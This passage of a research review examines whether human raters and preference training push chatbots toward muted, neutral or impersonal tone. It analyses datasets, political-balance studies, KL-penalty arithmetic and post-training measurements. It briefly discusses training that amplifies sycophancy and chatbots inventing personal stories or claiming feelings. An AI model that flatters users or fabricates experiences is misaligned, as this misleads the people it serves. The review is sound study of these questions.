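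That is the main weakness of expectancy as an explanation. A researcher can usually think of a norm that fits the result, and the experiments on health advice, climate change and workplace inquiries didn't first ask participants what tone they expected. A better test would record those expectations and then check whether they predict which speakers lose credibility. For now, the explanation is most convincing for complainants and employees, where the norms are fairly clear. (Whether a norm of calm speech is fair to people who speak differently is a separate question.)

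The prediction is even harder for chatbots because users don't agree on what a chatbot is for. Someone looking up a fact may expect a neutral answer, while someone talking about a bad day may expect sympathy. König and Jucks, whose 2019 experiment used a neutral question, suggest that readers may also expect a reply to match the question's tone. Researchers could use existing votes to check whether cheerful answers win more often after cheerful messages.

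### Cultural differences in the emotions people value

The German and American results may differ partly because of culture. König and Jucks note that people in German public debates tend to seek agreement among experts, while in the United States groups with opposing interests confront each other more openly. American readers may therefore be more used to emotional language and less suspicious of it.

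The psychologist Jeanne Tsai's work suggests another reason. Tsai distinguishes the emotions people feel from their "ideal affect", the emotions they would like to feel. In Tsai's research, European Americans tend to value excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese people do, and calmness less. These are average differences, and individuals within each group vary a good deal.

Ideal affect can influence whom people trust. In a 2014 study that Tsai co-wrote, people who especially wanted to feel excited or calm were more likely to choose a physician whose manner matched that feeling. Greater trust in the matching physician helped explain these choices. If raters respond to text in the same way, raters in the United States could reward enthusiasm more than raters in Hong Kong, even when judging identical answers.

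The health and climate experiments can't show whether this happened. The German participants were students who averaged about 23 years old, while the Americans were adults who averaged 47, and the two groups read about different subjects and answered different questions about credibility. Tsai's comparison of excitement and calmness, as described here, also didn't include Germany. A direct test would give the same neutral and enthusiastic replies to raters in several countries and ask each rater how excited or calm they would ideally feel.

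## Impersonal tone and neutrality in preference datasets

The best evidence that raters reward muted language comes from datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. Preferred replies sound slightly more impersonal, though the effect differs between datasets. People also tend to approve of balanced answers on contested subjects, but raters mark a chatbot down when it stays neutral by not answering.

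### Scoring how human a reply sounds

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measure human-like tone with GPT-2, an early language model. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of a reply and use GPT-2 to calculate how probable each combination is:

HumT = ln( [P("He said" + reply) + P("She said" + reply)] / P("It said" + reply) )

"Hello!" gets a positive score, because in GPT-2's training text people say it far more often than things do. Computer code gets a negative score. Replies with many warm words and frequent use of "I" tend to score high, and replies with long words and sentences tend to score low. The measure uses only the first 300 characters, so an opening pleasantry can affect the score a lot.

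Four students who knew the project judged whether a sample of texts sounded human, and their answers broadly matched the scores. Among chatbot replies, though, the score correlates at 0.87 with a similar measure of social closeness and at 0.45 with one of warmth, so a preference for low-scoring replies could be a preference for more distance or less warmth.

The researchers compared preferred and rejected replies to the same prompts in five datasets: PRISM, HH-RLHF, the Reddit data, a 2023 release of Arena votes and UltraFeedback. The preferred replies had a lower average score in all five. PRISM had the largest gap, with averages of 0.04 for preferred replies and 0.08 for rejected ones. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, which contradicts its conclusion.) Since e^0.04 is about 1.04 and e^0.08 about 1.08, the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on this measure.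 This percentage isn't a win rate, and an average gap of this size could mean anything from a slight to a fairly strong tendency in individual votes, depending on how widely the scores vary.

Greetings seem to be an exception. In PRISM, preferred replies to greetings scored 3% higher than rejected ones, which would fit a preference for friendly greetings over curt ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Arena votes, preferred replies scored lower than rejected ones in all ten topics, including life advice, and the difference was significant in every topic except mathematics.

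Not all of these results show what people think of chatbots. An AI model supplied UltraFeedback's labels, and AI raters may favor an impersonal manner more than people do. In MultiPref, Findeis and colleagues found that the more formally worded reply won 10 to 13 more pairs per hundred than it lost with human raters, and 17 more with GPT-4 Turbo as the rater. People wrote all the Reddit comments, so the votes on them can't show how readers react to a machine that sounds human.

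Weaker models may also have been chattier. In one Arena pair, a Llama model answered a programming question with "No problem, I can help you with that!" while Claude started explaining how to do it. The voter chose Claude, probably for the explanation rather than the tone. The comparison of scores doesn't adjust for the model or the length of the reply, so such votes count as evidence against human-like tone.

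Some human-sounding replies in PRISM were evasive. Asked whether trans women should compete in women's sports, Claude 2.1 began, "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue." The participant preferred a reply that began by describing the debate. The rejected reply scores as more human-like but is less informative. PRISM's gap may be the largest partly because its topics prompted many replies like this.

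### Comparing the two styles directly

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky also trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human. They trained it on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the lower score, using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. They then selected 500 new prompts on which the trained model sounded noticeably less human than the original, and collected three people's choices for each.

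The less human-like reply won on 40% of the prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that is not significant. If these percentages apply to all 500 prompts, the less human-like reply won about 53% of the time when either reply won, with a margin of error of about five points. That is compatible with a small preference for impersonal tone or with none. The lead was larger on prompts from PRISM (44% to 35%) than on those from UltraFeedback (38% to 37%).

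Even a clear win for the adjusted model would have been hard to attribute to tone, because the model had learned from replies that people preferred, and those may have been better in other ways. A second model, which the researchers had trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone, would have made a good comparison, but the raters compared the adjusted model only with the original.

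Many raters who chose the less human-like reply explained in their comments that they found it less wordy or more informative. The original model often opened with a compliment such as "What a great question!", which adds length without helping the reader. These raters wanted more information in fewer words, which the impersonal replies happened to provide.

Others objected to the AI pretending to have feelings. One prompt asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and the original model began by saying it was sorry. A rater wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". The rater objected to a machine claiming an emotion, and might well want sympathy from a friend. Other raters chose the original because it was friendly or felt less robotic.

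When the researchers simply instructed a model to use less human-like language, the replies were stilted, and people in a separate test disliked them. *Mind the Style* reports no significant difference between a friendly and a direct chatbot in ratings for naturalness (5.12 and 4.92) or helpfulness (6.16 and 5.98). A moderate change in style seems to have little effect on ratings when the task stays the same.

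### Reasoning, compassion and personal stories

A second analysis of PRISM deals with the problem of chatty, weak models. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, analysed 7,960 conversations and gave each of the 21 models its own term in the regression, much as LMSYS did for Arena. They used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text has a given quality, such as compassion. Its estimates for reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated (about 0.9) that the researchers multiplied them together to form one variable.

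They asked which qualities predict a reply's score, and which predict that it will score highest among the two to four replies offered.

| Quality of the reply | Coefficient for coming top | Coefficient for the score (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with nuance | 1.036 | 1.217 |
| Curiosity | 0.324 | −0.159 |
| Compassion | −0.097 (unclear) | 0.176 |
| Respect | −0.095 (unclear) | −0.057 (unclear) |
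| Personal story | −0.441 | −0.650 |
| Toxicity | 0.729 | −0.659 |

Reasoning with nuance has the largest effect by far, but Kyrychenko and colleagues overstate it. They report that a rise of 0.1 in this variable increases the odds of coming top by 18.18%. They calculated the effect of a full rise from 0 to 1, which is e^1.036 − 1, or about 182%, and divided it by ten. But effects on odds multiply, so a rise of 0.1 increases the odds by e^(0.1 × 1.036) − 1, or about 11%. That would raise a reply's chance of coming top from 25% to 27%. The same mistake understates the penalty for personal stories, where a rise of 0.1 lowers the odds by 4.3% rather than the published 3.57%.

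The penalty for personal stories is the clearest sign in these results that raters prefer an impersonal manner. But a chatbot has no personal experiences, so a story about its own childhood is also false. Raters may dislike such stories because they are made up, like the rater who didn't want a machine to say it was sorry.

In PRISM, compassion slightly raised a reply's score but did not make the reply more likely to rank first. This is poor evidence that raters reward muted language, since raters who wanted emotionally flat replies should have scored compassionate ones lower. Overall, replies did best when they contained careful reasoning and no invented experience.

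Toxic replies, which Perspective defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, got lower scores on average but were more likely to come top. This can happen if people disagree about such replies. Suppose ten people score three ordinary replies and a rude one. They all give the ordinary replies about 60, but four people give the rude reply 90 and the other six give it 10. The rude reply averages only 42, yet it comes top for 40% of people, compared with 25% if all four replies were equally likely to come top. A dataset that records only each person's top choice omits the six low scores.

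The real data fit this explanation fairly well. Toxic replies were clearly more likely to come top only in conversations about controversial subjects, and people who wrote toxic messages scored toxic replies higher than others did. Some of the "toxic" replies may just have been blunt, since Perspective's estimates are imperfect. Either way, a calm reply can be the safest choice on average and still often lose to a provocative one.

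### Finding differences without choosing them first

Both analyses of PRISM began with qualities the researchers had chosen, whereas Movva and colleagues derived theirs from the data. They represented the meaning of each reply as a list of 1,536 numbers, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to reconstruct the difference between two replies' lists from 32 features. Only about four features are active for a typical pair, so each feature has to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs.

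A language model describes each feature from five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the resulting values correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

The regression estimates the difference in win rate between replies that have a feature and replies whose rival has it. A gain of 9 points therefore means the reply with the feature wins about 54.5% of the time and its rival 45.5%. The last column below shows each estimate converted this way.

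| Dataset | The reply ... | Change in win rate (points) | Win rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 54.5% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | has a neutral tone without swearing | +14 | 57% |
| Arena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 39.5% |
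| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 53.5% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 54% |
| Community Alignment | is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 56% |
| Community Alignment | uses impersonal, analytical descriptions | −9 | 45.5% |

The gain for a neutral, formal tone in PRISM is the strongest result here in favor of muted language, but it is modest. It may also overstate the effect on ordinary choices, because Movva and colleagues compared only each participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated replies. For Reddit, they similarly kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

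PRISM's other features are less consistent on impersonal tone. "Neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" gains 5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" loses 8. These descriptions are nearly the same, so at least one must leave out something important about the replies. Impersonal advice also loses 6 points to replies with anecdotes or digressions, which doesn't fit well with the penalty Kyrychenko and colleagues found for personal stories.

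The descriptions are rough, with an average correlation of only 0.33 between a feature and its description across all the features in seven datasets. Each regression also tests only one feature, so if impersonal replies are often refusals, the estimate for the impersonal feature includes some of the penalty for refusing.

The features as a whole have better support. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of the annotators' written explanations mentioned at least one feature active in the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method seems to find differences that people notice, even if a short label doesn't always describe them well.

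### Why the setting matters

To compare datasets fairly, Movva and colleagues also had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. An informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis was a strong advantage in Arena. In PRISM, this tone had a negative effect, the largest effect of any feature. Flippant jokes helped a reply in Arena and on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

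The subject of a conversation probably explains some of this. People in PRISM often asked about religion, abortion or war, where a joke can easily seem callous. Kyrychenko and colleagues could compare subjects within PRISM, and the coefficient for reasoning with nuance rose from 0.766 in conversations on any subject to 1.304 in those about values and 1.453 in those about controversies. Since the raters came from the same pool, a difference between populations can't easily account for the increase. (Participants chose the type of conversation themselves, so the groups may still have differed a little.)

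Readers' expectations of the writer also matter. On Reddit, anecdotes and encouragement gain 10 points over practical guidance. When a parent writes "we waited until our daughter was thirteen and never regretted it", readers can treat it as evidence because it reports something that happened, whereas a chatbot would have made it up. Slang is normal among members of an online community but may sound like an imitation when a company's product uses it.

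Community Alignment's annotators often asked for practical help, such as travel plans or fashion ideas, and replies with impersonal description did 9 points worse in that dataset. The gain for optimism is harder to interpret because leaving out social criticism changes a reply's content as well as its tone. Someone who wants an outfit for a formal event may find a discussion of consumerism irrelevant rather than gloomy.

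The replies that raters choose between also differ. *HumT DumT* found that Arena's voters preferred less human-like replies, while Movva and colleagues found that they liked informality. The two analyses used different measures and different votes. *HumT DumT* used votes from 2023, when some competitors were weak models that chatted instead of answering. The later analysis used larger releases that included newer models, and the better models among these may have been more expressive. Neither result therefore cleanly measures what the voters thought of tone.

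Preferences about tone seem to vary less between individual raters than between settings. In PRISM, preferences about human-like tone did not vary significantly with race, gender, age or experience with chatbots. Kyrychenko and colleagues did find that people who thought an AI should reflect their own values gave less weight to nuanced reasoning and more to curiosity, and that people under 45 judged personal stories and toxicity more harshly. Preferences for compassion and respect were fairly similar across the groups.

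Individual annotators in Community Alignment rated enough replies for their preferences to be compared, and they disagreed most about layout. Overall, they preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They differed much less over whether a reply should focus on emotions and empathy. Their country affected how much they liked traditional, cautious advice. However, the replies varied so little in style that larger disagreements about tone could have gone undetected.

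Research on formality also suggests that people's preferences depend on the task. According to a summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), people who saw screenshots of a chatbot found formal language more appropriate only when the chatbot was asking for their medical history. In another study, people who could set a chatbot's formality chose, on average, a level between informal and moderately formal. A preference for formality also doesn't necessarily mean a preference for coldness, since MultiPref's raters favoured formal language as well as friendly and enthusiastic replies.

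### Balanced answers on political questions

PRISM can't show whether raters like neutrality or just dislike opinions they disagree with, because it doesn't record their positions on the issues. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, recorded the positions of 7,434 people in the United States on issues such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each participant read one reply on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it.

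Some replies argued for one side, some were balanced, and others were the models' ordinary answers. The balanced replies had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

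| Reply by GPT-5.4 | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

People on each side approved of a reply that agreed with them slightly more than a balanced one (by 0.06), and approved of a reply that argued against them much less. If the two sides are equally common, the balanced reply therefore has the highest average approval, although neither side likes it best. A preference dataset that pools both sides could reward neutrality in the same way, even if most raters would choose a reply that took their side.

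Balance lowers approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced reply than for one that agreed with them. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14 points lower. To someone who considers a question settled, presenting the other side is a mistake. One participant rejected a balanced reply about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

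Still, only 4% of ratings for the balanced replies were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided replies and 7% for ordinary answers. Participants praised the balanced replies' respectful tone and impartiality, and those who disliked them complained more often about clarity. Participants rated balanced replies at most 2% less fair than replies that took their own side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites an earlier user study in which people also preferred more neutral political responses.

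Raters scored each reply on its own, so the results might differ if they chose directly between a balanced reply and an agreeable one. The balanced replies also all came from one model and followed one fixed pattern. Even so, the study separates neutrality from agreement better than the votes in PRISM do, and its result is clear for political questions in the United States.

### Neutral answers and evasive ones

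In PRISM, a reply loses 8 points for asserting definitive opinions and 14 for declining to give any. A chatbot can avoid both penalties with a balanced reply that explains the issue without claiming a view of its own, while a refusal avoids only the first.

The content of the reply probably explains most of the difference. A reply such as "I don't take positions on political issues" gives someone who asked about a conflict no information about it. In the separate analysis of PRISM, the largest effect is a gain of 44 points for an informative answer of several sentences over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, which implies a win rate of about 72%. Replies with substantive information on abortion gain 11 points, and replies that lack it on Israel and Palestine lose 18.

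When a parent asks about a child's first phone, a response can open with "Parents disagree about this" and then give the case for waiting and the case for buying now. "I can't advise you on parenting decisions" is equally neutral, but the parent still has to look elsewhere for help.

Standard disclaimers seem to lower ratings. Replies in PRISM gain 8 points if they don't mention being an AI and 5 if they avoid the phrase "As an AI". That phrase often introduces a refusal, so raters may be penalizing the refusal instead. Raters who see the phrase often could also come to expect no answer after it.

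PRISM gives little direct evidence that annotators prefer replies that present both sides. The feature for replies that don't present both sides' arguments has an effect of 0 points. Movva and colleagues nevertheless conclude that annotators prefer multiple viewpoints, citing the gains for neutral discussions of religion and for non-partisan language. A preference for informative, restrained replies would explain those results equally well. Stray and colleagues provide better evidence for a preference for both sides because they controlled the format.

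Raters outside PRISM also dislike evasion. In Arena, Findeis and colleagues found that the reply with the more avoidant tone lost about 7 more pairs in every hundred than it won. In the analysis by Movva and colleagues, replies that refused a request lost 31 points, but that figure is a poor guide to political neutrality because many of the refused requests were for sexual or otherwise unsafe material, and voters preferred the model that supplied it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Whether raters penalize a refusal therefore depends on the request and the rater.

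A reply can be neutral without being evasive, so a good test has to measure the two separately. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this using a rubric from Anthropic and pairs of requests, one for each side of an issue. A language model judges whether the chatbot treated the two requests even-handedly, then rates each reply for how far it complied and how much it hedged. A chatbot that refuses both requests could be even-handed, but it would score badly for compliance. One that argues equally well for whichever side the user asks about would score well for both even-handedness and compliance, even though neither reply is neutral on its own.

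## How training can produce flatter text than raters ask for

A chatbot's flat tone after training on human choices is weak evidence that the raters liked flat text, because training doesn't reproduce raters' preferences in proportion. It can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit, or a disagreement into a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Much of a model's tone also comes from material that raters never judged.

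### Summaries that lost their emotion

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) measured flattening directly in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They took two small language models already trained on example summaries and trained them further on feedback, using emotional Reddit posts and news articles. They used software to score the sentiment of each summary, and report that the variance of these scores fell by 30 to 40% as the models replaced phrases like "deeply concerning" with plain factual statements.

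Variance measures how spread out the scores are, so it would also fall if every summary became cheerful. A small human test supports the researchers' interpretation. Three annotators rated the neutrality of 50 pairs of summaries, and the average rating, where lower means more neutral, fell from 3.4 before the feedback training to 2.1 after it. But the annotators did not judge which summaries they preferred.

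Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a penalty that is a standard part of this training. Reward models are imperfect, and a model that only pursued a high score might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the same replies. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the known solution to this problem:

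final probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

When the penalty β is very large, reward / β is close to zero for every reply and the final probabilities are almost the same as the starting ones, so a stronger penalty should eventually preserve the starting model's emotional variety. The published results show the opposite, both for training with a reward model and for direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use one.

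| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from start | Overlap with reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| With a reward model | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% | 36.2 |
| With a reward model | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% | 36.8 |
| With a reward model | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% | 37.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% | 36.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% | 36.4 |
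| Direct preference optimisation | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% | 36.7 |

The last column moves the wrong way too. By both measures, the models with the strongest penalty ended up furthest from where they started.

The penalty can't flatten text by itself, at least if training reaches the optimal solution. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two summaries earn the same reward, their relative probability stays the same as before training at any β, because exp(reward / β) is the same for both. A model that begins by writing three plain summaries for every emotional one would keep that ratio. Plain summaries would become more common relative to emotional ones only if they earned higher rewards.

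The figures don't strictly contradict the equation. Perhaps the very best-scoring summaries were emotional and most of the fairly good ones were plain, so the model could reach the emotional ones only when the penalty was weak. If so, the variance should climb back towards 0.210 once β is high enough. But the researchers tested β only up to 0.2 when training with a reward model, and with direct preference optimisation the variance was still falling at 0.5. Training may also have stopped far from the solution, or the β values may mean something different from what the equation implies. None of this explains why the reward favoured plain wording, if it did. A simple way to check whether it did would be to score an emotional and a plain version of the same summary with the reward model.

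The study's other evidence that the penalty suppresses emotional words is an estimate of how each part of the training pushes their probability up or down. For the penalty, 82% of the push was downward, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third component that limits the size of each update. These percentages are calculated separately for each component, so 82% isn't the penalty's share of the total downward push. If the three components had equal influence, that share would be about 38%. The published percentages also cover only emotional words, and the penalty tends to push down any word that the model has started to use more often.

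Weakening the penalty by 30% for emotional words raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158. This is the best evidence that the penalty matters in practice, but the direction of the effect is unexplained, as it is in the table. Krasitskii and colleagues accept that the reward model may contribute. Their claim that flattening is worse in Finnish and Hungarian is hard to check, because the variances after training (0.163 and 0.175) are higher than the variance for English (0.121) and they don't give starting values for each language.

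### A compromise that is nobody's favourite

Krasitskii and colleagues also suggest that neutral wording is a "low-risk" choice when raters disagree about emotion. Risk alone can't be the reason, since the objective contains the average reward. A style that earns +1 from half the raters and −1 from the other half has the same average as a style that earns 0 from everyone. For training to favor plain text, it has to earn a somewhat higher average reward than its rivals, which is quite likely if most people find it acceptable.

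Suppose two equally large groups of raters judge three replies to someone who has just quit a secure job to open a bakery.

| | Enthusiastic reply | Grave reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's score | +1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Second group's score | −1 | +1 | 0.3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain reply wins 33% of the first group's votes against the enthusiastic reply and 79% of the second group's, or about 56% of the pooled votes. It also wins about 56% against the grave reply. The plain reply therefore beats each alternative in the pooled votes, even though every rater prefers another reply.

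The plain reply can win even when most raters prefer the enthusiastic one. If the first group makes up 60% of raters, the plain reply still gets 51% of the votes against the enthusiastic one, because the second group's dislike of enthusiasm is stronger than the first group's preference for it. The enthusiastic reply wins only when the first group makes up more than about 63% of raters.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates this to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how they do on average against all the others. A single reward model fitted to mixed votes produces roughly this ranking. Critics have long argued that the rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly warns that averaging can dilute a style that a large group strongly prefers.

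The balanced political replies in Stray and colleagues' study are a real example of such a compromise. They had the highest average approval, although neither side liked them best. But a compromise needn't be emotionally flat. When participants in Huang and colleagues' study judged replies to personal news, moderate emotion scored as well as deep emotion and divided people less, while unemotional replies scored poorly. Training a chatbot on those pooled judgements would make it moderately warm. The compromise is unemotional only where raters disagree about which emotion is right and both sides can accept a reply with none.

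### How 56% of votes becomes 91% of replies

Training can then exaggerate raters' preference. If raters choose the plain reply over the enthusiastic one 56% of the time, a reward model would learn to score the plain reply about 0.236 higher. If the starting model is equally likely to write in either style, the solution makes plain text exp(0.236 / β) times as likely as enthusiastic text.

The same raters, with the same opinions, can produce different results depending on β. With β at 1, the ratio is 1.27 to 1 and the model writes plain text 56% of the time, which matches the votes. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 10.6 to 1 and plain text makes up 91% of replies. At 0.05, it makes up 99%.

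GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example. With β at 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well before reaching this solution, and whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the rewards. Even so, how often a trained model uses a style is a poor measure of how many raters wanted it.

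The same arithmetic can make a model more emotional. On the more cautious reading of Arena's coefficients, a very positive answer beats an otherwise equal neutral one about 51.4% of the time. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model would use the very positive style about 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how training amplifies a different preference, for replies that agree with the user. That amplification tends to make chatbots more flattering.

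Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think that raters also have a general preference for typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and helpfulness, and kept the correctness rating equal within each pair. The more typical reply, meaning the one that a base model found more predictable, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. (A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training, or post-training, that makes it a chatbot.)

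If typicality enters the reward with weight α, the solution raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, that power is 2, so a model that begins with 60% plain and 40% emotional replies of equal merit ends with a ratio of 36 to 16, or about 69% plain. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a better reward model wouldn't remove this bias, because even a perfect estimate of the ratings would include it.

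Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Those values can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured predictability per word fragment and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. Typical replies may also be clearer, so part of the effect could be a preference for better writing. Typical wording isn't always muted, either. After a death, the most predictable reply probably starts with "I'm so sorry for your loss".

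### Which words reward models score highly

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found no general preference for muted words in ten open reward models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. One model put "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy" near the top, and another preferred "freedom". Positive words scored higher on average. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models were not simply rewarding cheerfulness.

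Two results do point towards blandness. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and for some models this held after adjusting for sentiment. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit this pattern from their base models, so it could have arisen even if no rater preferred common words. Non-committal answers such as "depends" also scored well on questions about both the greatest and the worst thing.

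The experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models penalise emotion wherever it appears. However, results for one-word answers may not carry over to the tone of a paragraph, and the question makes an emotional word a likely answer. The models' strong penalty for hedges, described earlier, would make replies more assertive but not necessarily less warm.

### Tone that raters never voted on

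Developers usually train a model to imitate example replies, called demonstrations, before they train it on preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the effect of each training stage in Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

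| Version of Olmo 3 | Lost to demonstrations | Lost to preference training | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 38% | 23% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's diversity. A final stage of reinforcement learning made small further changes. Versions that skipped both demonstrations and preference training kept 93%. AI models wrote the demonstrations, with only two models writing those for Think, and a GPT model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so human raters can't be responsible for most of this narrowing.

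Less diverse answers aren't necessarily less emotional, since a set of equally gushing answers would also be uniform. The stage of training at which answers become less diverse also varies between model families. Demonstrations can clearly teach a model a particular style, however. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

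Comparisons don't necessarily correct such habits. The final Olmo models wrote much more uniform stories than the base model, yet an AI judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. A reader can choose the better of two stories without knowing that the next hundred will be much like it. Likewise, a rater may accept a calm, tidy reply many times and still find a chatbot dull after a month.

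Developers also influence the votes. Christian and colleagues note that developers write guidelines that raters then have to interpret. If developers ask for a professional tone in the guidelines, many votes shift in the same direction, and collecting more votes under the same guidelines doesn't remove the shift. This matters less for PRISM and HH-RLHF, whose raters got little or no guidance.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply similar reasoning to raters' working conditions. Random changes in mood tend to average out over many votes, but the reward model would learn the effect of persistent strain that shifts judgements in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis without data. The researchers propose looking for intense emotional validation, so if they are right, strained raters may make chatbots more emotional.

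Safety training could flatten text by teaching reward models to penalize words that often appear in unsafe or rejected examples. In one of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, a swear word in capitals scored as badly as "killers" and "massacres". Some names for minority groups also scored very low, probably because they appear so often in those examples. Angry or grim words might score badly for the same reason, even in a reply where anger or sorrow is appropriate, but the study didn't test this.

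The most direct influence is a written rule about style. OpenAI made two opposite changes to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant less than three weeks apart, which is too soon for people's tastes to have changed much. The models in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) had a professional default tone that suppressed negative emotion, but they could still write emotionally, and a single sentence, "You are very emotional", was enough to change their tone greatly.

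Punctuation shows how much can depend on the developer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before post-training and none after, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The 0.49 figure is based on only four dashes. Still, it seems unlikely that the two companies' raters had such different preferences about dashes.

### Emotional expression before and after post-training

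Measurements from 2026 show that post-training's effect on emotional language varies from one model to another. A common cause, such as raters' taste, would be more plausible if post-training muted emotion in every model.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes closest to showing a general muting. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal activity associated with each emotion. They then compared how strongly these patterns appeared in the base and post-trained models just before a reply to a user. Post-training weakened the patterns for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful", and strengthened those for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy". The shift was much the same for neutral and distressing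 questions (r = 0.90), so it looks like a general change of manner.

The finished model's replies were still personal. When told it was basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was "flattered by your kind words", while the finished model wrote that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The second reply is less enthusiastic but blunter, and it still mentions a feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the model away from both flattery and defensive hostility. A developer might well aim for that regardless of what raters prefer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human votes from that of the rest of post-training.

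Post-training affected other models differently. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that it made emotions more distinct inside a small Llama model as the model generated text, but made no difference in a Mistral model. These results measure how clearly a model represents emotions, not how emotional its replies sound.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions, repeatedly told them their answers were wrong, and had another AI model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Replies from Google's Gemma sometimes descended into apologies and despair. To find the cause, the researchers had base and post-trained models continue the same partly written replies. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training reduced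 it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. The post-trained Gemma introduced strong frustration into 6% of replies that had begun neutrally, compared with 2% for its base model.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to respond calmly. They collected calm replies by adding reassuring messages to the puzzles, removed those messages, and paired only 280 of the replies with frustrated ones to the same questions. One round of direct preference optimisation on these pairs cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, and the effect extended to other kinds of question. The researchers labelled the calm reply as preferred in every pair, without having raters compare the two.

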